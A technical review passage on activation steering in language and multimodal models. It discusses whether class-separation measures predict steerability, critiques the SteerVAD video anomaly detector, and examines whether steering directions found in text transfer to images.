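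Bhattarai and Alhanai slightly overstate their case when they call the ratio the best predictor. Mean alignment has a higher rank correlation, a measure that depends only on the order of the cases, in all six models, by 0.01 to 0.05. The ratio's rank correlation drops to 0.56 after controlling for dataset. The ratio may be better at identifying the few layers where steering works very well than at ranking the rest.

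The evidence on choosing a layer is weaker. In the Gemma and Llama models, the layer where the ratio best predicted steerability was within four layers of the one with the highest average steerability. In the two Qwen models, they were 11 and 13 layers apart.

### Why it might predict steering

To find out what the ratio tracks, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states with a known right answer. Each state was a sum of many overlapping feature directions, and only one of these, v₀, differed in average strength between the two classes. In 6,000 runs, they varied the number of dimensions, the number of features, how much the features overlapped, how many were active at once and how far apart the classes were.

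The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and v₀. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active background features and −0.01 with the overlap between features. The median correlation with the cosine within a single set-up was 0.92, so the strong result did not come from pooling different set-ups. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steering because it indicates how well the vector has recovered the true direction.

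The experiment supports only part of this plausible claim. For a fixed number of independent examples, the cosine formula above already implies that recovery improves as the ratio rises. The artificial classes differed only in v₀, so only sampling noise could make the vector deviate from it. In real data, a confound can raise the ratio while pulling the vector away from the intended direction.

Vector length may also explain some of the correlation in the real models. Bhattarai and Alhanai added αv without first scaling v to a standard length, so a longer vector produces a larger shift at the same α, and the squared length of v is also the numerator of the ratio. On the personality datasets, the numerator alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, where the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Length therefore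 can't fully explain the correlation, though in the smaller Qwen model it predicted steerability better than the ratio did.

### Agreement between pairs

Braun's experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat examined the 13th layer in more detail, using 36 datasets. Both d′ and mean alignment correlated significantly with steerability, the average effect at α = 1, and the share of questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The two classes formed separate groups along the difference-of-means line for easily steered behaviours but overlapped heavily for the least steerable ones.

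Braun also compared the length of each pair's difference with the length of the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because they pointed in conflicting directions and largely cancelled. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to a mean alignment with the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Relative to their average, the lengths within a dataset varied about as much for the more steerable behaviours as for the less steerable ones, so Braun attributes unreliable steering to variation in direction.

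Vector length complicates this result too. Conflicting pairs produce a short vector, and a short vector added at α = 1 will have a small effect whatever made it short. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a vector should weaken its effect without reversing it, at least when the vector is small. Repeating the experiment with all vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the link between conflict and average effect remains.

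Braun computed d′ on the same examples that produced the vector, which inflates d′. The inflation can't have been large for the behaviours whose classes still overlapped, but it makes the exact values hard to compare with values computed from other sample sizes.

The evidence that separation predicts reliable steering is strongest when separation is measured along the line on which steering moves the hidden states. The thesis overstates this by concluding that separation predicts reliable steering whichever line is used to measure it. Separation along LDA's line had no significant correlation with separation along the difference-of-means line, which is unsurprising given how easily LDA separates so few examples in so many dimensions.

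### How far the evidence reaches

These studies report correlations, and something else could cause both good separation and good steering. Braun suggests that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour might produce both. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to an intervention, because its method projects the hidden states into a larger space, which changes their separation. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised a measure similar to the separation ratio for several behaviours but not all. Better separation accompanied better steering only some of the time, and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, steered strongly even with a lower ratio. The ratios came from small samples, so the result is suggestive at most.

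Both main studies also used multiple-choice answers and one steering method. Steering that raises the logit for answer B may not have a similar effect on free text, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether steering reduces fluency more when the classes are well separated. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other methods that add a fixed vector but are unsure about methods that multiply the hidden state by a matrix.

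Other predictors use information that separation leaves out. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied each text model's output matrix to hidden states from intermediate layers and measured how often the correct next word already had the highest score. Across 24 concepts and five models, the peak of this rate over the layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect. Billa expects steering to do almost nothing when the peak is below 0.05, and above 0.1 it is probably worth trying. In one model, a trained classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

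Billa's 24 concepts all had two answers, balanced groups and consistent templates. Across five concepts with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Thresholds for the separation ratio might be just as sensitive to task format, which is another reason to use the ratio mainly for comparisons within one model and one kind of question.

Separation describes a whole dataset and may be of little use for predicting how steering affects a single input. For medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between a classifier's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a different way to predict whether an individual attempt will work. The model is steered for the first few tokens, and a predictor uses the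 difference between its hidden states and unsteered ones to predict whether the full answer will show the concept. On concepts outside its training data, this predictor reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

### When to proceed

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the steering vector at each layer of a text model as a classifier, and steers only at layers where its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, exceeds 0.7. But it scores the vector on the same dataset that produced it, so a layer can pass even when there is no real difference between the classes. For example, two samples of 16 from a single class in 128 dimensions would pass easily, with about 98% of examples classified correctly.

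Holding back some examples fixes this. A reasonable rule would be:

1. Split the examples in half, keeping all versions of one image or prompt on the same side, and compute the vector from one half.
2. Run the label-shuffling test on that half and require p < 0.01. When searching over many layers, divide 0.01 by the number of layers and increase the number of shuffles accordingly.
3. Project the other half onto the vector and require d′ of at least 1. For bell-shaped classes of equal spread and size, this means classifying about 69% of new examples correctly, close to the published threshold.
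4. Among the layers that pass, start with the one that has the highest ratio, and run a small steering trial against random vectors of the same length.

The cut-offs are conventions, and no experiment shows that steering starts to work at d′ = 1. If a concept fails to meet them, the next step is to check for clusters within each class or collect more pairs. If only the ratio is low and the held-out d′ is good, the trial is still worth running.

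Applying the rule to multimodal models is an extrapolation. In the nearest test, Wang and colleagues compared how accurately a linear classifier could identify emotions at each layer with how well steering worked there. The correlations were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36 in the three models, and the best layer for classifying was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for steering. These results give little support for choosing an image-steering layer by separation alone, though they do not refute the rule, because classifier accuracy is not the same measure as the separation ratio. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a clearer gap between classifying and steering in their robot-control model. A linear classifier could read progress on a task almost perfectly, but adding its direction did not produce the intended actions.

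Mixing text and images also distorts the ratio. Suppose each class is half text and half images, and the modality gap between them has length g. The gap adds g²/4 to the variance of each class. For the classes 4 units apart in 128 dimensions, a gap of 20 units would lower the ratio from 0.0625 to 0.035, although d′ would stay at 4 if the gap were perpendicular to the line. If one class contained more images than the other, part of the gap would enter the numerator instead and make the classes look better separated than they are. Khayatan and colleagues' safety contrast is open to this error. Computing every measure separately for text and image inputs avoids both distortions.

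## Choosing attention heads by class separation

Ranking attention heads by separation ratio lets a researcher intervene on a small part of a layer. *Steering and Rectifying Latent Representation Manifolds in Frozen Multi-modal LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SteerVAD, a system that detects abnormal events in video. It is built on InternVL3-8B, an open multimodal LLM whose weights stay unchanged. SteerVAD uses class geometry to choose four heads, and small trained networks then rescale their outputs.

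### From 784 heads to four

The task is to score how likely each moment of a video is to be abnormal. Cai and colleagues used two public collections. UCF-Crime has 1,900 surveillance videos with 13 types of anomaly, such as shoplifting, arson and road accidents. XD-Violence has 4,754 videos from films, sports and online sources, with six types.

InternVL3-8B has 28 layers of 28 heads, and every head outputs 128 numbers per token. The selection has four steps:

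1. Draw 1% of the training videos at random (about 16 for UCF-Crime), cut them into segments of 48 frames, and drop examples from the larger class until there are as many normal as abnormal ones.
2. Show the model 16 frames from each segment with a prompt about abnormal events, and record the output of all 784 heads.
3. Compute each head's separation ratio between the abnormal and normal examples.
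4. Keep the four heads with the highest ratios.

The balancing in step 1 matters because the algorithm sums the squared distances from each centroid instead of averaging them. When every class has n examples, summing divides each head's ratio by n, which doesn't change the ranking. If the classes were unequal in size, the larger one would dominate the denominator.

Ranking all the heads took 0.14 seconds and required no training. Cai and colleagues also tried two slower measures. The silhouette score compares each example's distance to its own class with its distance to the other class, and nearest-neighbour purity is the share of an example's neighbours that have the same label. Both measures gave the same four heads as the ranking, so the ranking probably did not miss better heads in which one class lies on both sides of the other.

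The four heads are in layers 18, 21, 22 and 23, counting from 0, and ten runs with different random seeds all selected them. Lower-ranked heads varied more between runs. Any two runs shared between 11 and 19 of their top 20 heads, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. The ranking is therefore not just noise, even though using so few videos must inflate every ratio. But a confound could still produce the same selection each time. If abnormal footage tended to come from worse cameras, heads that respond to image quality could rank highest in all ten runs.

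### Rescaling each dimension

SteerVAD has no further use for the centroids once it has its four heads. It does not add the difference between them to anything. Instead it changes each head's output h by

h′ = h ⊙ (1 + s·g)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the overall strength for the scene. The vector g has 128 entries between −1 and 1, and each head has its own. Each coordinate of h is thus multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2. With s = 0.8 and g = (1, −0.5, 0), the factors are 1.8, 0.6 and 1, so a head output of (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (3.6, −0.6, 0.5). With s = 0, nothing changes.

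Small networks compute s and g from a context vector c, the 3,584-number final hidden state at the first generated token. The network for s has two layers. Each head's network for g compresses c to four numbers and expands them to 128. A logistic classifier takes the 512 rescaled numbers from the four heads and outputs the probability of an anomaly. The system smooths this probability over time.

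The networks and the classifier learn together from the calibration examples. The training objective is the classification loss plus 0.1 times the average of s² over normal examples, which keeps s near 0 for those examples. The reported training time and speed imply only about 116 examples per pass through the data, so the 519,170 trained weights amount to more than 4,000 per example. A ratio this high would normally lead to overfitting, but the results on new videos suggest that it did little harm here.

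Unlike addition, scaling changes each coordinate in proportion to its current value, so it can't introduce a signal that is absent or reverse the sign of one that is present. Its effect also depends on the choice of axes, even though rotating a head's 128 coordinates and undoing the rotation in the matrix that follows would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Cai and colleagues describe the scaling as amplifying the dimensions relevant to anomalies, but there is no particular reason why a single coordinate should correspond to a concept like "weapon" or "crowd".

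### Results and rivals

The usual metric for UCF-Crime is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random abnormal frame gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. SteerVAD reached 87.15%, and results across the ten seeds ranged from 87.05% to 87.21%. The table shows the results when Cai and colleagues changed one part at a time.

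| Version of SteerVAD | AUC on UCF-Crime |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.15 |
| Without the overall strength s | 85.94 |
| Adding a vector instead of scaling | 85.02 |
| One fixed scaling vector | 84.21 |
| Linear classifier on the four heads' unmodified output | 81.33 |
| Heads from the middle to last layers | 84.68 |
| Random heads | 69.57 |
| Heads from the first to middle layers | 63.16 |

Choosing heads by class separation scored 17.6 points higher than choosing them at random, but 15.1 of those points came from taking heads from the later layers. Ranking by separation added the other 2.5, a worthwhile gain for a calculation that takes a fraction of a second.

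The system needed few labels. Using all the training data instead of 1% raised the AUC by only 0.27 points, and labelling whole videos instead of segments lowered it by 0.14 points. Class balance mattered more, since a ratio of nine to one in either direction reduced the AUC to about 83.7. The AUC was 85.91 with two heads, 87.09 with eight and 86.88 with sixteen. Cai and colleagues apparently compared these settings on the test videos, which would slightly favour the final system.

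The closest competitor is *HiProbe-VAD* (Cai and Zheng, 2025), an earlier system with the same lead author. It trained a logistic classifier on the hidden states of a single layer without altering them. The layer was chosen by a score that combines the separation ratio of each coordinate with a second measure of class difference and the entropy of the values. For InternVL2.5, this selected layer 20. HiProbe-VAD reached an AUC of 86.72 on UCF-Crime, compared with 83.21 using the last layer and 78.60 using layer 16.

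On XD-Violence the score is average precision (AP), which penalises false alarms among the highest-scoring frames. SteerVAD reached 83.02 and HiProbe-VAD 82.15. So SteerVAD leads on both collections, but by less than a point, and it had the newer InternVL3. Cai and Zheng's own system rose to 87.01 on UCF-Crime when they gave it 16 frames per segment instead of eight. With the two other base models that appear in both papers, the older system did better:

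| Base model | UCF-Crime AUC, HiProbe-VAD | UCF-Crime AUC, SteerVAD | XD-Violence AP, HiProbe-VAD | XD-Violence AP, SteerVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 82.26 | 81.52 | 76.32 | 74.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.89 | 84.11 | 80.94 | 79.82 |
| InternVL2.5 / InternVL3 | 86.72 | 87.15 | 82.15 | 83.02 |

Cai and colleagues ran both systems on InternVL3 to test transfer between UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. SteerVAD scored 71.31 when trained on UCF-Crime and tested on XD-Violence, 0.65 points higher than the other system. It scored 81.04 in the opposite direction, 0.22 points higher. But Cai and Zheng had reported 77.04 and 81.35 for the same transfers with the older InternVL2.5. Prompts and other settings probably affect these scores more than whether the system rescales anything.

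A later method also does well without altering any features. In *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) read the feedforward activations in the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B, a model about a quarter of the size of InternVL3-8B, and reached 87.53 on UCF-Crime and 84.24 on XD-Violence. Their method learns from the full training sets, with one label per video, so its scores are not directly comparable with SteerVAD's. They also tried a plain difference of means as a detector. It scored 85.92 on UCF-Crime, higher than the 83.20 from the model's own probability of answering "yes", but on XD-Violence it scored 71.94, lower than the 73.93 from that probability.

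Wei and colleagues applied their procedure to different parts of the last layer in three models, and attention outputs performed worst in all three. They used the combined output of all heads in that layer, so selected heads from earlier layers may still be a good choice. But the result suggests that heads are not an obvious place to look for abnormal events, and that a comparison with feedforward activations would have been useful.

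### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The most striking result in the ablations is the rise from 81.33 with unmodified features to 87.15 with rescaled ones. Cai and colleagues attribute it to reshaping the classes so that they come apart. A few lines of algebra suggest another explanation. If the classifier has weights w and a constant b, its score for a rescaled feature vector is

w·h′ + b = w·h + s·(w·(g ⊙ h)) + b

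Without the middle term, this is the ordinary linear classifier. The middle term lets the weights on h vary with s and g, which both depend on the context vector c. The full system therefore receives 3,584 numbers about the scene that the baseline does not. It may do better because of this extra information, regardless of how the rescaling changes the geometry.

The additive version makes this clearer:

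w·(h + s·g) + b = w·h + s·(w·g) + b

Here the new term doesn't depend on h. It is the score of a second classifier that uses only c, and it is added to the first classifier's score. If s and g were the same for every scene, the term would be a constant, which can't change the order of the segments and so can barely affect the AUC. The additive version still beat the baseline by 3.7 points, presumably because of c or differences in training. Fixed scaling shouldn't help a linear classifier either, since the classifier can get the same effect by changing its weights.

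Scaling beat addition by 2.1 points, so it may help to let the scene determine how much each feature counts. But the decisive control, a linear classifier that reads both c and the unmodified output of the four heads, is missing. If that classifier scored close to 87, detection would not need the rescaling. Such a score is quite likely, because HiProbe-VAD reached 86.72 from one complete hidden state.

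Cai and colleagues also plot the features in two dimensions. The classes overlap before rescaling and form two compact clusters after it. This separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because training pushes s towards 0 for normal scenes and lets it rise for abnormal ones. The system could therefore separate the classes by multiplying their features by different factors, even if the heads held no information about anomalies.

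### One centroid for 13 kinds of anomaly

Arson and a car crash have little in common except that both are unusual, so it is doubtful whether "anomaly" has a meaningful centroid. In their theoretical appendix, Cai and colleagues concede that the class is a union of distinct subgroups. They write that no continuous series of realistic videos leads from arson in a building to a collision in the street. Their argument for using a centroid anyway goes roughly like this:

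1. The videos in each subgroup form a connected set, so a path of gradual changes leads from any one of them to any other.
2. An attention head is a continuous function of its input, and continuous functions turn connected sets into connected sets.
3. Each subgroup therefore forms one connected piece in the head's output space.
4. Pre-training puts these pieces into a "bounded and largely contiguous region", so their common centroid represents the class.

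Step 4 does not follow from the others, and Cai and colleagues assert it without measuring it. Continuity keeps each subgroup in one piece but doesn't limit the distance between the pieces. For example, if two subgroups lie on a line, one from −2 to −1 and the other from 1 to 2, the continuous function f(x) = 10x moves them to between −20 and −10 and between 10 and 20. Each is still connected, but the gap between them has grown from 2 to 20, and their common centroid is at 0, where there are no examples. The function f(x) = x/10 is also continuous and would bring them closer together. Boundedness doesn't ensure that the subgroups end up close together either, because it only means that some finite region contains everything.

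Overlap between subgroups would help a little. As Cai and colleagues point out, someone who breaks a car window to steal something belongs to two subgroups, and connected sets that share a point form a larger connected set. But a connected set, such as a ring, can still have an empty centre.

The claim may still hold in part, because heads rank higher when the subgroups lie close together. Suppose one head places normal scenes around (0, 0), arson around (6, 0) and crashes around (0, 6), with a variance of 1 on each coordinate within every group and equally many arson and crash scenes. The centroid of the anomalies is (3, 3). Its squared distance from the normal centroid is 18, but the spread between arson and crashes also adds 18 to the variance of the anomaly class, so the ratio of squared distance to summed variance is 18/22, or 0.82. If a second head places both arson and crashes around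 (4, 0), with the same variance within each group, its ratio is 16/4, or 4. The second head ranks far higher, although the first puts each kind of anomaly further from normal scenes.

So the subgroups need to lie together only in the four selected heads, which is a much weaker requirement than the one in step 4. However, the ranking can miss heads that separate particular anomalies well. This may have mattered little for SteerVAD, because ranking by nearest-neighbour purity, which does not require the subgroups to lie together, gave the same heads.

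The AUC varied widely between types of anomaly. It was 95.17 for assault and 89.64 for road accidents, but 75.47 for burglary, 68.84 for abuse and 59.02 for arson, which is not far above guessing. The plain average of the 13 types is 81.0, lower than the overall figure of 87.15, presumably because the overall figure also includes the entirely normal videos. Cai and colleagues suggest that burglary and abuse can look like ordinary behaviour, which is plausible, but they don't explain the low score for arson. A poor common centroid could produce the same pattern, so these figures don't establish the cause.

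Wei and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that one direction is not enough. They compared how activations vary in videos with violent events and in normal videos, and found that the extra variation was spread over the equivalent of about 13 to 17 directions, depending on the model. They caution that these directions need not match types of event. A more direct test of step 4, which would take little computation, is to compute a centroid for each of the 13 types in the four heads and check whether these centroids are closer to one another than to the normal centroid.

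The appendix also predicts that a new type of anomaly will form a new piece away from the normal region, so that SteerVAD can detect it without recalibration. SteerVAD reached an AUC of 72.21 without recalibration on UBnormal, a third video collection. Wei and colleagues got 69.01 on the same collection from the "yes" probability of their much smaller model, so the evidence for this prediction is modest.

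### Better detection, same generation

Cai and colleagues call their method steering, but the rescaled features h′ go only to the separate logistic classifier, never back into InternVL3. They couldn't be fed back in a single pass, because s and g depend on a hidden state from the last layer, which the model computes only after the four heads have produced their output.

SteerVAD can also describe the anomalies it finds. When a segment's average score exceeds 0.5, the system gives the original frames to the unmodified model again and prompts it to describe what happened. The rescaling therefore affects which segments get a description, but not the wording. The experiment shows that a classifier can detect anomalies better with the rescaled features, but it does not show whether later layers would use the change, which steering requires.

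Choosing locations before intervening seems to help steer text-only models. *REAL* (Zhan, 2026) selected modules inside language models and intervened on them during generation. This gave an average relative improvement in truthfulness of 20% over inference-time intervention, an earlier method that adds vectors to selected heads. The selected modules also worked for truthfulness questions from domains outside the selection data.

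To show the same for SteerVAD, a researcher would have to run the model twice on each segment. The first pass provides s and g. In the second pass, h′ replaces h in the four heads, and the model runs its remaining layers and answers whether anything abnormal is happening. The networks for s and g may need retraining with the model's own answer as the target, because a scaling that works for a separate classifier might not work for the layers that follow the heads.

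A successful change would raise the AUC of the model's probability of "yes" on new videos. The gain should exceed the gains from equally large changes to random heads and from using the s and g of a different video. Counting "yes" answers to abnormal segments would not be enough, because that count would also rise if the model answered "yes" to everything. Raters who don't know which version of the model wrote each description could then check the descriptions against the footage.

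## Using directions found in text on images

Contrasting sentences are easier to collect than contrasting pictures, so using directions computed from text to steer the hidden states of images would save a lot of work. This may be possible because most multimodal LLMs contain a language model that learned from text alone before its developers connected it to a vision encoder and trained it further. Rajaram and colleagues cite earlier work that found fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a language model already has. If visual training does the same, layers that learned to use a "pizza" direction from words may also use it for pictures.

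The modality gap makes this uncertain, because a sentence about pizza and a photograph of one can be far apart. If the gap were the same offset g for every concept, it would cancel in a difference of means:

(μ(A) + g) − (μ(B) + g) = μ(A) − μ(B)

But the classes may differ along one direction in the text region and along another in the image region. Even if the directions match, adding the same vector to a hidden state in the other region may have a different effect, because later layers are non-linear.

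### Vectors from the text-only model

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered multimodal models with vectors from text-only models. They used vectors from Gemma 2 to steer the 3- and 10-billion-parameter versions of PaliGemma2, which is built on it, and vectors from Llama 3.1 to steer the 8-billion-parameter Idefics3.

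For each concept, such as counting or spatial relations, they collected 20 short sentences and marked the word that expresses it, for instance "three" in a sentence about apples. Their "mean shift" vector is the average hidden state of the marked words minus the average for other words in the same sentences. They also tried the weights of linear classifiers and directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions.

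To choose the layer and strength, they tried 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a collection of questions about images. They then tested the most accurate combination on 150 other questions. For spatial questions in the smaller PaliGemma2, the most accurate combination was layer 5 with α = 1. These were the lowest layer and the highest strength they tried, so a wider search might have found something better.

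They used prompting as a control. GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions for each concept, and they kept the one that worked best on the same training questions. The chosen instructions raised or lowered test accuracy by at most two points. They did not compare their vectors with random ones.

Mean shift raised accuracy on spatial questions by up to 7.3 points, but most of the gain came from steering the text tokens:

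| Model | Unsteered | Text tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

With 150 questions, a gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers. Steering only the image tokens produced four more correct answers in the first model, one fewer in the second and five more in the third. The largest gain in counting was 3.3 points, or five answers. The abstract attributes this gain to mean shift, but in the detailed results it came from a sparse autoencoder, and mean shift gained at most 2.7 points. The spatial results suggest that text directions still work on text tokens after visual training, but they are weak evidence that the same directions work on image tokens.

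Gan and colleagues report their largest gain on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. With the layer and strength chosen on CV-Bench, mean shift raised Idefics3's counting accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%, a gain of 34.2 points (95% confidence interval 29 to 39). On Super-CLEVR, which is meant to be harder, the same model gained only two points, from 66.5% to 68.5%.

Oddly, the unsteered model did worse on the easier pictures. Many of its errors on CLEVR may have come from something other than poor counting, such as the form of its answers, which a vector made from number words could have corrected. Reading its wrong answers would help settle this. Testing random vectors would show how much of the gain depends on the concept. This is in doubt because a vector for attributes such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved spatial answers in the smaller PaliGemma2.

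The better evidence that text directions work on image tokens comes from a small colour experiment. Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange picture and added a "red" direction from a text-only sparse autoencoder to the image tokens alone. As they increased the direction's strength, the model's most likely colour word became "orange" and then "red". With a green picture and a "blue" direction, it became "teal" and then "blue". The intermediate colours would be hard to explain if the direction merely made the model more likely to produce the word "red" or "blue". These few examples suggest that the text direction combined with the colour in the picture.

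### Class directions in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues' text vectors steered LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens no better than random vectors did, even though linear classifiers could predict an image's class from those tokens. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, these classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on features from some dedicated vision models.

Image-derived vectors did work, mainly in the early to middle layers. When Rajaram and colleagues steered the model's representation of a photograph of two lions towards "backpack", the model described two people in lion costumes at a lower strength and two people wearing backpacks at a higher one.

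They computed the unsuccessful text vectors in two ways. The first took the difference between two class names' vectors in the output matrix, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. The second took the difference between the hidden states the language model produced when it processed the names as text.

Their explanation, which builds on the zeroing experiment, is that the model has stopped using the image tokens by the time text and image directions become similar. Human raters looked at what activated a sample of neurons and sparse-autoencoder features at five depths. In later layers, more of these neurons and features responded to the same thing in both text and images. The explanation is plausible, though the raters examined only 25 autoencoder features and 50 neurons per layer.

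The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Much of the gain in Gan and colleagues' work came from text tokens, and a concept like counting is much broader than a class like "backpack". A vector from two class names is also probably noisier than an average over many sentences. Text directions probably do affect image tokens in some models and for some concepts, given the colour experiment and the modest gain from the image tokens of Idefics3.

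### Models that generate both text and images

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer more systematically in three models that generate text and images token by token with the same weights: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). For each of eight concepts, they computed one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They used the activation at the last token of each sentence and the average activation over all the tokens of each image. They scaled every vector to unit length and added it to a block of neighbouring layers while the model generated text or an image.

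A language model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and judged which showed more of, say, happiness. A tie counted as a failure. Zeng and colleagues measured the success rate at ten steering strengths, five in each direction, and summarised it by the area under the curve of success rate against strength. Recovery is this area for the transferred vector divided by the area for the native vector, which comes from the same modality as the output. On 320 separate pairs, the model's judgements agreed reasonably well with those of human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

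At UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered an average of 84% of the native effect on images, and image vectors recovered an average of 74% of the native effect on text. The 74% figure excludes left–right because its native text vector barely worked. Left–right failed almost everywhere, recovering an average of 8% on images and 1% on text in the few settings where the native vector worked well enough to compare.

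In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did. Recovery at the middle layers averaged 123% and 129%. This seems to be mainly because the image vectors in these models were poor, with a native area of only 0.44 and 0.43, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Image vectors transferred to text less well in these models, except in the late layers, where recovery reached 87% and 91%.

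Recovery compares vectors over their own ranges of strength rather than at equal strength. Zeng and colleagues ended each setting's range just beyond the point where outputs broke down. In UniAR, the range was ±10 for image vectors applied to images and ±15 for text vectors applied to images. A recovery of 100% therefore means that both vectors work equally well over their own ranges, but the text vector may need a higher strength to match the image vector.

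The main experiment also had no random vectors. Steering along left–right failed, which partly makes up for this by showing that the judge did not credit every change. Steering in both directions also helps. If damage to an image looked like dirt, for example, it would count against the vector when the target was "clean".

Directions found in text can bring unintended associations into images. A vector from colloquial to formal sentences put people in suits and stacked laundry neatly, although the sentences differed only in wording. An English-to-French vector produced mansard roofs and vintage cars, but it also made people look more feminine.

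All of these image experiments concern pictures that the model generates. They don't test whether a text vector would change how UniAR interprets a photograph that a user supplies.

### How directions can align across the gap

Happy sentences and happy images yield similar steering vectors, even though Zeng and colleagues found that they lie far apart in UniAR's middle layers. There, the average happy image is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. For the other concepts, the same ratio ranges from 7 to 40. Yet the happy–sad vector from text and the one from images have a cosine of 0.47, while random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

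Four points in two dimensions can reproduce both numbers:

| | Sad | Happy | Happy minus sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | (0, 0) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| Image | (886, 0) | (901, 8) | (15, 8) |

The happy image is √(15² + 8²) = 17 units from the sad image and 901 units from the happy sentence, which is 53 times as far. The cosine between the two differences is

(0 × 15 + 8 × 8) / (8 × 17) = 0.47

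The large gap along the first coordinate has no effect on this cosine because each difference uses points from only one modality.

The ratio of 53 partly reflects how Zeng and colleagues built the emotion pairs. They changed only the facial expression, so most image tokens stayed nearly the same and the two image averages were close together. The ratio was lowest for depth, at 7, where the subject fills most of one picture and a tiny part of the other. Reading one token from each sentence but averaging over each image could also add to the distance. But the modality gap does not depend on this choice, since it also appeared when they compared single tokens after a form of re-centring. The average cosine was then about 0.17 within each modality and −0.17 between text and images.

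Adding the text vector (0, 8) to the sad image moves it to (886, 8). This is still 15 units from the happy image, and no other strength brings it closer. A direction with cosine c to the correct one can reduce the distance to a target to √(1 − c²) of its original value at best, which is 88% for c = 0.47. Even so, the happy–sad vector from text recovered 105% of the native effect on images. The image evidently doesn't have to reach the happy-image centroid to look happier. Later layers may respond mainly to the part that the text and image directions share.

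Another experiment suggests that a transferred vector can achieve high recovery without pointing in nearly the same direction as the native one. When Zeng and colleagues steered text with a mixture of the text vector and a random direction, the area under the curve fell only from 0.56 to 0.50. An equal mixture would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the text vector. The image vector scored 0.47, slightly less than the mixture.

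### How well the cosine predicts transfer

A researcher who has a text vector and a few image pairs could compare the two directions before trying to steer. The results for UniAR's middle layers show how far this would help:

| Concept | Cosine between text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (blue–red) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
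| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth (far–near) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Left–right | −0.02 | 0.07 | – |

When text vectors are applied to images, higher cosines mostly go with better recovery. The rank correlation was 0.76 across UniAR's three blocks of layers, excluding left–right. For image vectors applied to text, it was only 0.17. Colour has the best-aligned directions but the second-worst recovery on text. The two depth vectors are almost at right angles, yet they transfer well both ways, perhaps because more than one direction can make a scene seem near or far.

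Across all three models, with recovery averaged over both transfer methods, the rank correlation was 0.38. The ordinary correlation was 0.22, so a straight line would explain only about 5% of the variance. The p-value for the rank correlation was below 0.01, but this is probably too low because the 63 points are not independent. They include the same seven concepts at three depths in each model.

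The negative correlations may partly result from how recovery is calculated, since dividing by a weak native effect gives an unstable ratio. When Zeng and colleagues used only the transferred vector's own effect on images, the rank correlation changed from −0.27 to 0.42 in Emu3.5 and from −0.12 to 0.32 in Liquid, though neither new value was significant. Noise in the vectors also lowers the cosine. In these two models, emotion vectors computed from different halves of the image pairs agreed less well than most other vectors did. A low cosine is therefore a poor reason not to try a text vector on images, though a high one is mildly encouraging.

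### Why transfer into text may fail

Wang and Li (2026), in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*, found that text vectors steered image generation well but image vectors transferred poorly to text. Zeng and colleagues describe three differences from their own work. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, a model with separate weights for generating language and images. They computed both kinds of vector from contrasting text inputs, so their image vectors did not come from pairs of pictures. They also measured the effect on short answers to questions, where a vector's influence may be less visible than in a free description.

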